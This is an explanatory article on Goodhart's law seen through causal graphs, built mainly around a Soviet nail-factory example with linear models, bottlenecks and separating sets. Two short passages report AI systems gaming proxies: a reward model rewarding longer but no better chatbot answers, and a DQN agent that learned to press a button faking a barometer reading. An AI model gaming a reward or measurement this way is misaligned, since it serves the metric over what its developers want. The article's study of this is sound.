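# Goodhart's law in causal networks: when optimising an intermediate variable damages the other paths to a goal

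## Causal graphs, interventions and proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and people now apply it outside economics, to exam results, hospital statistics and the training of AI systems. People often cannot act directly on a goal, so they act on an intermediate variable that helps to produce it. If their actions also affect the goal by other routes, they can do damage along those routes, and the goal may end up worse than if they had done nothing. This is one way Goodhart's law can arise, and causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, make it possible to say fairly exactly when it can happen.

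### Two wordings of the law

Goodhart's own case already involved an intermediate variable, the money supply. An encyclopedia entry in his voice, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes how central banks adopted money supply targets in the early 1970s. Their final aim was to control inflation, and the money supply seemed like something they could manage as a step towards it.

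The plan needed a stable link between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes how the Bank of England assigned him to test for one. The results, published in 1970, suggested a quite stable link, both for narrow money and for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much of this failure to the rule change itself, because banks now competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. The equation for narrow money remained reliable. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the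 equation for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart joked about this pattern for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, traces the first reference to the law to his paper on British monetary management. The memoir calls the remark a jocular footnote and quotes a slightly different version, which specifies that a government is exerting the control and omits "tend to".

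The version most people know came two decades later, from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

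Goodhart predicts that a relationship between two quantities will probably fail, whereas Strathern describes how well a single quantity measures, so a reader could easily miss that there is a second variable. Neither wording gives a reason for the breakdown or implies that the thing people care about gets worse. For example, an exam might stop separating strong students from weak ones while everybody learns as much as before. Net harm, meaning a fall in the goal itself, is a stronger claim and needs a mechanism.

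Strathern uses "target" to mean a number that an authority tells other people to hit, but in the causal literature it usually means the variable one wants to improve. From here on, "target" has the causal meaning, and "proxy" means the number that people pursue in its place.

### The nail factory

John Wentworth's post *Constructing Goodhart* looks for a model in which optimising something close to the goal leaves people worse off than not optimising. A proxy equal to the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size doesn't have this effect, because the option with the highest proxy score tends to be a good one, and optimising harder still helps on average. Wentworth therefore turns to a causal graph, using the example of Soviet nail factories. In the story, which may have begun as a joke, planners judge a factory by the number of nails it makes, so it produces huge numbers of tiny,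 useless nails.

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. With mould size standing in for what Wentworth calls mould shape, the factory's graph has these arrows:

- machine count → number of nails
- mould size → number of nails
- mould size → size of nails
- number, size and strength of nails → economic value

The manager controls machine count and mould size directly, so these are the action variables. Economic value is the target. The number of nails is the proxy, the variable the planners measure and optimise in place of value.

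A path is a route through the graph that follows the arrows from cause to effect. Machine count has one path to value, through number. Mould size has two, one through number and the other through the size of the nails. Because number lies on at least one causal path from an action variable to the target, it is a mid-chain proxy. Nail size is a parallel node, a variable that affects the target by a path that does not pass through the proxy, and so is strength. (If the manager could change nothing except the machine count, number would lie on every path to value, which would make it a bottleneck.)

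A graph without loops can still represent feedback, such as a factory selling valuable nails and buying more machines with the money. This is usually done by treating this year's machine count and next year's as separate variables, so that the arrows only run forward in time.

### From arrows to equations

An arrow shows that one variable affects another, but not by how much or in what way. A structural causal model adds this information by giving each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random part of its own. In a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz explains that the random parts are the only source of uncertainty in the model, so once they have their values, everything else follows. For the factory, the number of nails would be a function of machine count, mould size and a random part that covers breakdowns, absent workers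 and whatever else the graph leaves out.

Simple models also assume that the random parts are independent of each other. If bad steel both jammed the machines and weakened the nails, the random parts of number and strength would be correlated. An adequate graph would then need a variable for steel quality, with arrows to both number and strength.

The equations run only from cause to effect. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023), a statistics paper, treats them as assignments and writes them with an arrow instead of an equals sign. Mould size helps determine the number of nails. One could rearrange the equation to calculate mould size from the number of nails, but changing that number would not change the mould.

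### Observing a value and setting it

That one-way character separates an observation from an intervention. Observing P = p means selecting the cases in which the proxy happened to take the value p. Intervening, written do(P = p), means setting the proxy to p from outside, regardless of its usual causes. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) defines the operation as replacing the variable's equation with a constant. On the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves all the others in place, as *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) illustrates.

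*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example of a correlation that breaks down under intervention. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and, to some extent, births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might therefore restrict the sale of rings. This would not have the intended effect, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

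In an invented example, 100 of 200 couples plan to settle down and 100 do not. Among the planners, 90 buy rings, and 60% of planners have a child whether or not they bought one. Among the rest, 10 buy rings, and 20% have a child, again regardless of the ring. The 100 couples with rings therefore have 54 + 2 = 56 births, a rate of 56%, while the 100 without have 6 + 18 = 24, a rate of 24%. Rings predict births rather well in observational data. Giving every couple a ring cuts the arrow from plans to rings, and the birth rate is then (60 + 20)/200, or 40%. The rate is also 40% if rings are banned.

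*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* describes how to get the 40% without running the experiment, using a method statisticians call adjusting for the direct causes. One calculates the birth rate among ring-buyers separately for planners (60%) and non-planners (20%), then averages the two rates, weighting each by that group's share of all couples, not its share of ring-buyers. Each group makes up half of all couples, so the answer is again 40%.

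This works only if somebody has recorded the couples' plans and drawn the graph correctly. The data alone cannot guarantee that the graph is correct, because two different causal models can generate identical observations. In an example from *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*, a model in which the season affects a garden sprinkler's setting may fit the records no better than one with that arrow reversed. People reject the reversed model because they know that turning on a sprinkler doesn't change the season.

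Ring sales lie on no causal path to births, so changing them does not affect births. The number of nails does affect economic value, since more nails of the same size and strength would be worth more. But the factory manager cannot directly perform do(number = n). The manager can buy machines or change the mould, and changing the mould also affects the nails' size and strength.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

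The total effect of an action variable on the target is the change in the target when someone sets the action variable to a new value and lets everything downstream respond. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the proxy, and the direct effect is the rest. A direct effect can still pass through variables other than the proxy. The mould's direct effect on value, for example, passes through the size of the nails, which is not the variable the planners count.

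In a linear model there is a simple rule for computing these. Linear means that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its random part. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models* (2012) uses the standard name for the weights, path coefficients. With letters for the coefficients, the factory becomes:

```
number = a × machines + b × mould + random part
size   = c × mould + random part
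value  = d × number + e × size + f × strength + random part
```

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

```
value = ad × machines + (bd + ce) × mould + f × strength + random parts
```

One extra unit of machinery therefore changes value by *ad*, and one extra unit of mould size changes it by *bd* + *ce*. We get each total by multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the products. The paths through number make up the indirect effect (*bd* for the mould), and the remaining paths make up the direct effect (*ce*). A bigger mould makes fewer but larger nails, so *b* is negative and *c* is positive. If value rises with both number and size, the mould's indirect and direct effects on value have opposite signs.

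The same rule holds for a graph of any size. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* writes the whole model as z ← Bz + u, where z is the vector of variables, B is the matrix of coefficients and u is the vector of random parts. Solving for z gives z = (I − B)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse expands into the series I + B + B² + B³ + …, which ends because a graph without loops has a longest path. The entries of B² are sums over paths of two arrows, and those of B³ are sums over paths of three.

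The effect of do(P = p) on the target can differ from the effect of a practical intervention that moves the proxy. Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, examine this difference for obesity and cancer. Nobody can set a person's obesity directly, but people can act on its causes. They show that if such a cause affects cancer only through obesity, the hypothetical do-intervention has the same effect as the real one. If the cause also affects cancer in other ways, the do-intervention captures only part of the real effect, and in simple linear models that part is the indirect effect.

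Suppose, using invented figures, that each kilogram of body weight adds 3 cases of some disease per 10,000 people. An exercise programme that takes off 2 kilograms prevents 6 cases through weight loss and another 4 by routes unrelated to weight, for a total of 10 fewer cases. Smoking might also take off 2 kilograms and so prevent the same 6 cases, but add 30 through the lungs and blood vessels, for a net increase of 24. An analyst who knew only the effect of do(weight) would predict 6 fewer cases in both instances. In the factory, adding machines is safe because it affects value only through number, while changing the mould also affects value by other routes.

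Direct and indirect effects are harder to separate outside linear models. A direct effect can be isolated by holding the proxy fixed and changing the action, but there is no equally obvious variable to hold fixed for an indirect effect, and for a time the concept seemed to have no operational meaning. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gave it one. In the factory example, the indirect effect is the change in value when the old mould still determines the size of the nails, but the number of nails is what it would have been under the new mould. For the direct effect, the new mould determines the size and the number stays as it was under the old one. The same approach defines effects along any chosen set of paths. In linear models these definitions reduce to the path products above, but in other models the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. If a nail's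 worth depends on its size, for instance, a thousand extra nails are worth more at the old size than at the new one, so no single figure for "the value of more nails" is right for both. The linear rule is safest for small changes, over which the curves are close to straight.

### The proxy and the record of it

So far "the number of nails" has meant the actual number, but the planners see only a figure in a report. That figure is a separate variable. An arrow runs from the actual number to the reported figure, but none runs from the reported figure to the value of the nails.

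Mateusz's diagrams also treat measurement as a separate variable, but put it in a different place. The intervention affects the target, which then affects the measurement, so the measurement is downstream of what people want. A mid-chain proxy is upstream of the target, as when the nail count helps to cause economic value and the reported count is a side branch.

This separates two failures that people often confuse. A manager who writes a false figure in the report performs, in effect, do(report = r). The report then no longer depends on the nails, and neither their number nor their value changes. A manager who fits a smaller mould and reports honestly has made more nails, and any loss of value comes from their smaller size. An auditor who counts the nails would catch the first manager but find nothing wrong with the second.

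Goodhart's example of broad money does not fit neatly on either side. Borrowers did deposit the money they had borrowed, and a bank that counted those deposits counted correctly. But the deposits came from a gap between two interest rates, not from a rise in spending, and Goodhart leaves open how much they inflated the figures.

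## How raising a mid-chain proxy harms other paths

A manager who fits a smaller mould and reports the count honestly has deceived nobody, but the factory's output may be worth less than before. In *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth generalises from the factory to any causal graph in which people notice that an intermediate variable predicts good results and then start optimising it.

### The argument and its premises

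Broken into steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The proxy predicts the target. Factories that made more nails have usually produced more value.
2. Some actions that raise the proxy also move parallel nodes. A smaller mould makes more nails, and it makes them lighter.
3. The optimiser gives the parallel nodes no weight. Planners who judge a factory by its nail count neither reward size nor penalise its loss.
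4. The optimiser therefore accepts trade-offs that damage the parallel nodes, and the damage may add up to net harm.

People choose the proxy because it predicts the goal, and that link can be real. If iron deliveries vary from month to month while the mould stays the same, months with more nails also have more value. But those records don't show what a different mould would do, because nobody changed the mould.

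Buying machines is safe in Wentworth's graph only because machine count has no path to value through nail strength. If the factory paid for new machines out of its steel budget, it would have to buy cheaper steel, which would make weaker nails. Any shared pool of money, time or attention can add a second path like this, so actions with only one path to the target are probably rarer than they appear in a tidy diagram.

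The planners may give size no weight even though they know tiny nails are useless, because they have no practical way to grade a million of them. When size has no weight, a manager who is maximising the count will choose a smaller mould over a new machine if the mould yields more extra nails per rouble.

Wentworth deliberately says only that the damage "potentially" adds up to net harm. If nobody had ever tuned the mould, it would be as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking it might improve the nails. He expects systematic damage only because most real factories have already made the improvements that involve no trade-off.

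### A linear model with two paths

A small linear model shows how a proxy can predict the target well and still be harmful to push. Let A be an action variable, P the proxy, Q a parallel node and T the target:

```
P = aA + e
Q = cA + f
T = bP + dQ
```

The random parts e and f are independent of each other and of A. For the factory, A could be how far the manager shrinks the mould, in which case *a* is positive and *c* is negative.

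Raising P by one unit without changing A would change T by *b*. But the manager can raise P only by changing A. Raising P by one unit means changing A by 1/*a*, which also changes Q by *c*/*a* and therefore T by a further *cd*/*a*. The full effect on T is *b* + *cd*/*a*.

An analyst with past records sees neither of these numbers. The analyst fits a line through old values of P and T, and the slope of that line is the covariance of T and P divided by the variance of P. Since T is *b*P + *d*Q, the covariance is *b* var(P) plus *d* times the covariance of Q and P. The only thing Q and P have in common is A, so their covariance is *ac* var(A). This gives three different answers to the question of what one more unit of the proxy is worth:

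```
P set directly:         b
P raised through A:     b + cd/a
slope in past records:  b + acd × var(A)/var(P)
```

Suppose *a* = *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = −2, with var(A) = 0.1 and var(P) = 1. The slope in the records is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, so each extra unit of the proxy has gone with 0.8 more of the target in the past. But the effect of raising P through A is 1 − 2 = −1, so each extra unit gained this way will lower the target by 1.

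The gap comes from how little A used to vary. Let *r* be the share of the proxy's past variation that was due to A, which is *a*² var(A)/var(P), or 10% here. The slope in the records is then *b* + *r* × *cd*/*a*, so the records include the side effect at only a tenth of its size. The slope is positive and the push harmful whenever the side effect is larger than the benefit *b* but smaller than *b*/*r*, which here is between 1 and 10 times the benefit. If A had caused only 1% of the past variation, the range would run up to 100 times. So the less people have varied A in the past, the more damage they can do by using it to raise P, even though the slope in the records is positive. If A had caused all the variation, the slope would have been −1 and nobody would have picked P as a proxy.

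A record of A would help, but more records of the same kind would not, because 0.8 is the exact slope and has no sampling error. Fitting T to P and A together gives coefficients of 1 for P and −2 for A, from which the analyst can work out the −1. However, A has hardly varied, so the estimate of its coefficient may be rather imprecise.

The side effect can also be beneficial. If *c* and *d* are both positive, raising P through A does more good than the old slope predicts, for the same reason.

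Suppose A averaged 0 before the optimiser fixed it at 3. The average of P rises by 3. The old line predicts that T will rise by 2.4, but it falls by 3. With A fixed, all the variation in P comes from e, so a line fitted to the new records has a slope of *b*, which is 1. The new records also scatter less around this line than the old records did around theirs. Anyone who checks only the new records will find that the proxy predicts the target better than before, although the target is on average 3 units worse. To see the harm, they would have to compare the average of T before and after the change.

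If *c* is 0, all three numbers equal *b*, and raising the proxy helps however much Q matters to the target. So a parallel node does not cause harm by itself. If e and f were correlated, as in the case of bad steel, the slope in the records would change, but the effect of acting through A would not. An action that raises the proxy does harm only if it also affects the target by another path, through Q or some other side effect, and the loss on that path is bigger than the gain through the proxy.

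### The nails in numbers

In a linear model, each equal increase in the proxy does the same harm as the last. The effect of a mould's size is not linear, because there is usually a best size. As an invented example, suppose a factory has 1,000 kilograms of iron and casts nails of *m* grams each, and that each nail is worth 10*m*²/(*m*² + 25) kopecks (100 kopecks make a rouble). A very heavy nail is worth almost 10 kopecks, a 5-gram nail 5 kopecks, and a very light one almost nothing.

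| Weight of a nail | Number of nails | Value of one nail | Value of all nails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 g | 100,000 | 8 kopecks | 8,000 roubles |
| 5 g | 200,000 | 5 kopecks | 10,000 roubles |
| 2.5 g | 400,000 | 2 kopecks | 8,000 roubles |
| 1 g | 1,000,000 | 0.38 kopecks | about 3,846 roubles |

The planners' figure improves with every row, while the parallel node, size, gets worse. The target rises by 2,000 roubles, falls back to its starting value, and then drops to less than half of that.

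Harm to a parallel node is therefore not always net harm. Reducing the nails from 10 grams to 5 harms their size but is still a good decision. Whether a given nail count represents net harm also depends on the starting weight. A factory that goes from 10 grams to 2.5 loses nothing overall, but one that goes from 5 grams to 2.5 loses 2,000 roubles.

Making nails 1% lighter gives about 1% more of them, but it also lowers the value of each nail, by about 0.4% at 10 grams, 1% at 5 grams and about 1.6% at 2.5 grams. The turning point is therefore 5 grams, where the percentage lost on each nail equals the percentage gained in number.

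Suppose every factory the planners have seen uses a 10-gram mould, and iron deliveries vary between 900 and 1,100 kilograms. Output then ranges from 90,000 to 110,000 nails, worth 7,200 to 8,800 roubles, so each extra nail is associated with exactly 8 more kopecks. Extrapolating from this, the planners would wrongly expect a million nails to be worth 80,000 roubles, about twenty times what they actually fetch.

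Even planners who know that size matters can get the sign wrong if they assess number and size separately. In the step from 5 grams to 2.5, doubling the number of nails at the old size would add 10,000 roubles, while shrinking the original 200,000 nails would lose 6,000. These effects sum to a gain of 4,000, but the step actually loses 2,000 because the 200,000 extra nails are small as well. Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect outside linear models, and here the discrepancy is large enough to make a bad decision look good.

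Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* separates the two kinds of harm in more general terms. Neth calls a proxy that covers only some of the features that matter, such as the nail count, a subset proxy. Maximising such a proxy can drive every omitted feature down to its lowest possible value. This does not prove that the overall result is worse, because sometimes the same state maximises both the proxy and the thing people care about. In the factory, this would happen if no mould smaller than 5 grams existed, because the manager would choose the smallest size and get the best possible output.

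### Failures that look similar

Several other failures also begin with a proxy that used to predict the target. They differ in what happens to the target when someone raises the proxy.

Random noise in the proxy, which Wentworth set aside at the start, tends only to make the top-scoring factory look better than it is.

When a proxy and a target are linked only by a shared cause, raising the proxy doesn't raise the target. In the linear model, this happens when *b* is 0 and *c* and *d* are positive, so that P has no effect on T but both depend on A. The wedding rings example has this structure, with couples' plans as A. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version of this for a reward model, a program that learns to score a chatbot's answers. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores.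 Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper classes this as a generalisation of the noise problem and predicts that the two will behave similarly. The smaller mould differs from both because its effect on the other path can reduce the target below its starting value.

In other cases, people change a measurement without changing what it measures. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy example of a dog in Scotland that wants a walk. High air pressure makes sunshine in the next period 90% likely, and the dog can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. The dog can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high". Going out without a coat earns 8 points in sunshine and loses 8 in rain.

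Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on this problem ten times each, with the pressure itself hidden. In the version where each period's pressure was independent of the last, A2C learned every time to wait for a genuine high reading, and its average score was 4.15. DQN learned every time to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and its average score was 2.05. Ashton guesses that DQN mixes genuine high readings with ones the dog produced because it learns from a stored memory of past experience that leaves out earlier actions. If so, it makes an error similar to that of the analyst who fits one line through all the old records without knowing what A was.

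Pressing the button did not make the rain any heavier, whereas fitting a smaller mould really does spoil the nails.

A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* suggests overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data, as a simpler example of Goodhart's law. A reply accepts that overfitting can be shown on a causal graph but points out that most of its remedies are specific to it and would not help with, say, management. The usual check for overfitting, testing the model on held-back data, would not reveal the problem in the linear model either. Held-back records from the same past would confirm the slope of 0.8, but raising the proxy would still do harm.

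### Where the classifications put it

The most widely used classification comes from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set out his four kinds:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the proxy into a region where the old relationship doesn't hold.
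- *Causal*: the optimiser's own action makes the relationship collapse.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals makes it collapse.

The nail factory has a claim to three of these.

This failure looks causal because selecting and intervening give different results. The regressional and extremal failures that Manheim and Garrabrant describe need only selection, where the optimiser picks among existing cases. In the linear model, when the optimiser selects cases with a higher P, T is higher by 0.8 for each unit of P, and T falls only when the optimiser acts through A.

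The factory can also fail through selection alone, without anyone intervening on the nail count. Suppose planners see 99 factories with 10-gram moulds and learn that more nails mean more value. If they then give a prize for the highest count, it will go to a hundredth factory with a 1-gram mould, whose output is worth least. This is extremal Goodhart, and the comments on *Constructing Goodhart* give a similar geometric example. Someone wants to maximise *x* + *y*, can measure only *x*, and must keep *x*² + *y*² at or below some limit, say 2. Well inside the limit, raising *x* raises the sum. At the edge, *x* can only rise if *y* falls, and pushing *x* all the way takes the sum from its best value of 2 down to about 1.41. The trade-off begins at the boundary, so it looks like a change of regime.

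The original Soviet story involves planners who set the measure and a manager who responds to it. Manheim and Garrabrant class such cases as adversarial Goodhart and call them cobra effects, after the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. In their version, the regulator uses an incentive to tie the agent's goal to the metric, and the agent then finds and changes a cause that the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. The mould fits that description quite well, but in their diagram of the cobra effect, the neglected cause affects only the metric, whereas the mould also affects the goal.

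Causal seems the best of the three labels because the harm occurs even in the linear model, which has no extreme region and no second agent.

Manheim and Garrabrant list three causal cases of Goodhart's law. In a *shared cause intervention*, the regulator sets a variable that affects both the metric and the goal. In an *intermediary intervention*, the regulator sets a variable on the causal path from the goal to the metric. In *metric manipulation*, the regulator changes only the metric, as when a teacher alters grades. None of their three diagrams has an arrow from the metric to the goal, so none quite fits a mid-chain proxy.

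The shared-cause case is the closest to the nail example, since the mould affects both the count and the value. Their example is a teacher who drills general test-taking skills, after which a pupil's score on one test is less useful for predicting the score on another. They note that the drilling need not make the outcome worse. But in the nail example the count is itself a cause of value, so the two remain linked after the intervention.

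The missing arrow appears elsewhere in the paper as an *ignored additional cause*. In one version of this, a goal has several causes and the metric reflects only some of them, as with economic value and the number of nails. Manheim and Garrabrant class it as a non-causal effect because a regulator who merely selects on such a metric will get regressional or extremal failures. That is right for selection, but the nail factory's manager carries out a shared cause intervention on a graph with an ignored additional cause. The paper therefore has both parts of the mechanism, but under separate headings.

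Their general definition of a Goodhart effect, a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, also fits slightly awkwardly here. In the linear example with A held at 3, the old line fails, but the new one is steeper and tighter. Someone looking for a weakening correlation would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

Later writers have used the categories more loosely. Ashton (2020) says that the relevant recorded failures in AI are most often of the shared-cause type, and describes this type as a system learning to maximise the metric instead of what its programmer ultimately wanted. On that reading, almost any badly chosen objective would count, even if no variable drives both the metric and the goal.

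Another approach sorts proxies by their position relative to the target. A parent proxy causes the target, a child proxy is an effect of it, and a sibling proxy shares a cause with it. A disconnected proxy is correlated with the target but has no causal link to it. An exam mark is a child of what the student has learned, and ring sales are a sibling of births. The nail count is a parent of economic value, but it remains a parent whether the manager buys machines or changes the mould, so the label does not distinguish the harmless action from the harmful one. Distinguishing them requires a graph that includes the action variables.

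Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a machine learning model that ignores the causal structure it learns on ends up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. They distinguish ordinary confounding, a new structure they call mirror confounding, and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Going by the names, the wedding rings belong under confounding, and the chain from mould to number to value is most like a cascade. That chain would do no damage without the second arrow, from the mould to the size of the nails.

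Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts failures by what the optimiser got wrong about the causal graph. The optimiser can be wrong about which arrows exist (structure), how strongly or in what way one variable affects another (function), or the distribution of the random parts. The nail factory's heap of tiny nails could come from any of these errors, depending on what the planners believed. If they didn't realise that the mould affects size, the error was one of structure. If they knew this but thought a 1-gram nail holds nearly as well as a 10-gram one, it was one of function. If they knew what each nail can hold but misjudged how often builders would need heavy ones, they were wrong about the distribution of the random parts.

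Mateusz also maps Garrabrant's kinds of Goodhart onto the scheme. Causal Goodhart becomes a failure to understand the structure, illustrated by an intervention that is not upstream of the target. The mould, by contrast, is upstream of the target along two paths. Extremal Goodhart becomes a special case of an error of function, which would cover planners who extrapolate from 10-gram nails to 1-gram ones.

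There is also disagreement about whether the optimiser's action changes the causal structure or only reveals it. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, gives the example of a regulator who removes birds because they eat crops, and alludes to China's attempt to do so. The causal graph is the same as the nail factory's, since killing the birds saves the grain they would have eaten but loses grain to the other pests they would have eaten. Manheim counts a case as causal Goodhart if the regulator's action changes the causal structure, but not if the regulator has merely got the structure wrong. He puts the birds in the first group.

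Mateusz argues that, strictly speaking, an intervention on a variable cannot change a causal diagram in this way. It only appears to when the diagram left something out and the effects ran through "invisible side channels". This seems to describe the bird example better. Shooting the birds cuts their population off from its usual causes, but the arrow from birds to pests already existed. This matters because people can look for a missing arrow before they act, in this case by finding out what the birds eat.

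Accounts of causal Goodhart differ on whether the harm requires a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it can occur without uncertainty or a misunderstanding of the relationships, but in his post later the same month, Manheim calls it "always a mistake of understanding". Mateusz traces all Goodhart problems to misunderstanding the causal relationships. He argues that anyone who knew every relevant fact, and had the computing power to use it, could work out the best action.

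In the factory example, these positions seem closer than they sound. A manager who is paid by the nail and casts them at 1 gram may understand the graph perfectly, but he wants something different from the planners. If the planners understood it equally well and could foresee what he would do, they would pay him differently or fix the mould at 5 grams. So somebody has made a mistake, but it may be about how the manager would behave rather than about nails.

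## When a proxy is a bottleneck

*Constructing Goodhart* makes an exception for a proxy that lies on every path from the inputs to the output. Wentworth calls such a proxy a bottleneck and expects optimising it to work fine. Whether a proxy is a bottleneck depends only on the arrows in the graph, so people can check this without knowing any equations.

### The deletion test

A proxy P is a bottleneck for a chosen set of action variables if every causal path from those variables to the target passes through P. You can test this by deleting P and its arrows from the graph, then following the remaining arrows forwards from each action variable. P is a bottleneck if and only if no route reaches the target.

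If we delete the number of nails from the nail factory's causal network, machine count no longer has a path to economic value, but mould size still has one through the size of the nails. The number of nails is therefore a bottleneck for the choice of machine count but not for the choice of mould.

The test only makes sense if there is a path from the action to the goal before the proxy is deleted. For example, if a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, there is no path from the restriction to births even before ring sales are deleted, so ring sales pass the test despite being useless as a proxy.

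Fixing the value of a bottleneck stops the actions upstream of it from affecting the target. In symbols, T has the same distribution under do(A = a, P = p) as under do(P = p), whatever the value of a. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, work through this for a chain X1 → X2 → Y in which each variable is 0 or 1. The nine options are to do nothing, set X1 to either value, set X2 to either value, or set both in one of four combinations. Only five are distinct, because setting X1 doesn't affect Y once X2 is fixed, so the four combinations duplicate the two options that set X2 alone. Their rule cuts the arrows into X2 instead of deleting X2, which gives the same answer because any path through a variable has to enter it.

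When a proxy P is a bottleneck, an action can affect the target T only through P. Two actions that leave P at the same value in every individual case therefore also leave T at the same value. Whether a higher P is better still depends on the equations.

### Which actions are allowed

The same proxy can pass or fail depending on what the manager may change:

| What the manager may change | Route left after deleting the number of nails | Bottleneck? |
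| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine count | none | yes |
| Mould size | mould → size → value | no |
| Both | mould → size → value | no |
| Machine count, with the money coming out of the steel budget | machines → steel → strength → value | no |

Allowing more actions can only add routes, so it can turn a bottleneck into an ordinary mid-chain proxy. Forbidding actions can do the opposite. Planners who have no better measure than the nail count can still make the count a bottleneck by fixing the mould themselves and letting the manager decide only how many machines to run.

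The test ignores causes of the target that no allowed action can influence. The strength of the nails affects their value, and a housing boom might too, but if the manager can influence neither, the variation they cause is unrelated to the manager's choices. So a proxy can be a bottleneck even if it explains very little of the target's variation. Wentworth says the number of nails is a fine proxy for choosing machine count, which implies that his phrase about every path from the inputs covers only the inputs being chosen. Read strictly, the phrase would also cover steel, and the number of nails would not be a bottleneck.

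### The everyday sense of the word

In ordinary speech, a bottleneck is whatever currently limits output. Suppose a workshop sells sets of one hinge and one handle. With P thousand hinges and Q thousand handles, it can sell T = min(P, Q) thousand sets. If P is 3 and Q is 5, hinges are the bottleneck. Making more hinges raises sales until P reaches 5, after which extra hinges don't increase sales.

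Whether P is also a bottleneck in the graph depends on how the workshop gets its extra hinges. If it buys them with spare money, the only path to sales runs through P. P is then a bottleneck at every value, including 6, where one more hinge adds nothing.

The workshop could instead move workers from handles to hinges, which opens a second path through Q. Suppose each move adds 1,000 hinges and removes 1,000 handles. After one move there are 4,000 of each, and sales rise from 3,000 sets to 4,000. After a second move there are 5,000 hinges and 3,000 handles, so sales fall back to 3,000. After five moves there are 8,000 hinges but no handles, so there are no sets to sell. Hinges were the limiting factor at the start, but they were never a bottleneck for this action. A manager whose bonus depended on the hinge count would have reason to keep moving workers until no handles were made.

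### Using several proxies together

When no single variable is a bottleneck, a group of variables may act as one. A group is a separating set if every causal path from the action variables to the target passes through at least one of its members. The test is the same as for a single variable, except that one deletes the whole group at once. If the manager controls the machines and the mould, the number and size of the nails form a separating set. If the manager also chooses the steel, the set must also include the nails' strength.

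*Constructing Goodhart* presents number, size and strength as a cross-section of the graph that is enough to determine value. A separating set only needs to cover the routes by which actions can affect the target, so it doesn't have to be enough to determine value.

If people measure every member of a separating set and know exactly how the members combine to produce the target, they can work out how any action will affect the target. Apart from some noise, this is as good as measuring the target itself, so the Goodhart problem disappears. For instance, planners who saw both the number and the weight of the nails, and knew what a nail of each weight is worth, would correctly choose the 5-gram mould.

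Knowing how the members combine is the hard part. Without the formula, the planners can see only that lighter moulds make more nails. No mould beats another on both number and weight, so the planners cannot rank them from those figures alone.

The planners might try a scorecard that gives one point per thousand nails and *w* points per gram. The 10-gram mould, with its 100,000 nails, then scores 100 + 10*w*. The 5-gram mould, with 200,000, scores 200 + 5*w*, and the 1-gram mould, with a million, scores 1,000 + *w*. The 5-gram mould beats the 10-gram one only if *w* is below 20, and it beats the 1-gram one only if *w* is above 200. No value of *w* satisfies both conditions, so the best mould can never win. Multiplying number by weight doesn't help, because the product is always the same 1,000 kilograms of iron. The planners could therefore measure everything the choice of mould affects and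 still have no good way to choose one.

### Which variables are worth setting

A bottleneck carries all of an action's effect on the target, but it may not be the best variable to act on. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) examines which variables are worth setting. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions whose average payoffs are unknown. In this version, each action fixes the values of any set of variables, possibly none. The person choosing knows the causal graph but not the equations, and sees the target after every round. Planners who can't measure the target don't get that feedback, so the results address which variables to act on but not which to measure.

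Their simplest result is that if the target shares no hidden cause with any variable upstream of it, the only intervention worth considering is to set all of the target's direct causes. Any other action produces a mixture of values for those causes, and the average payoff of a mixture can't be higher than that of its best component. In a chain Z → X → Y with no hidden causes, fixing X at its best value is therefore at least as good as any action on Z.

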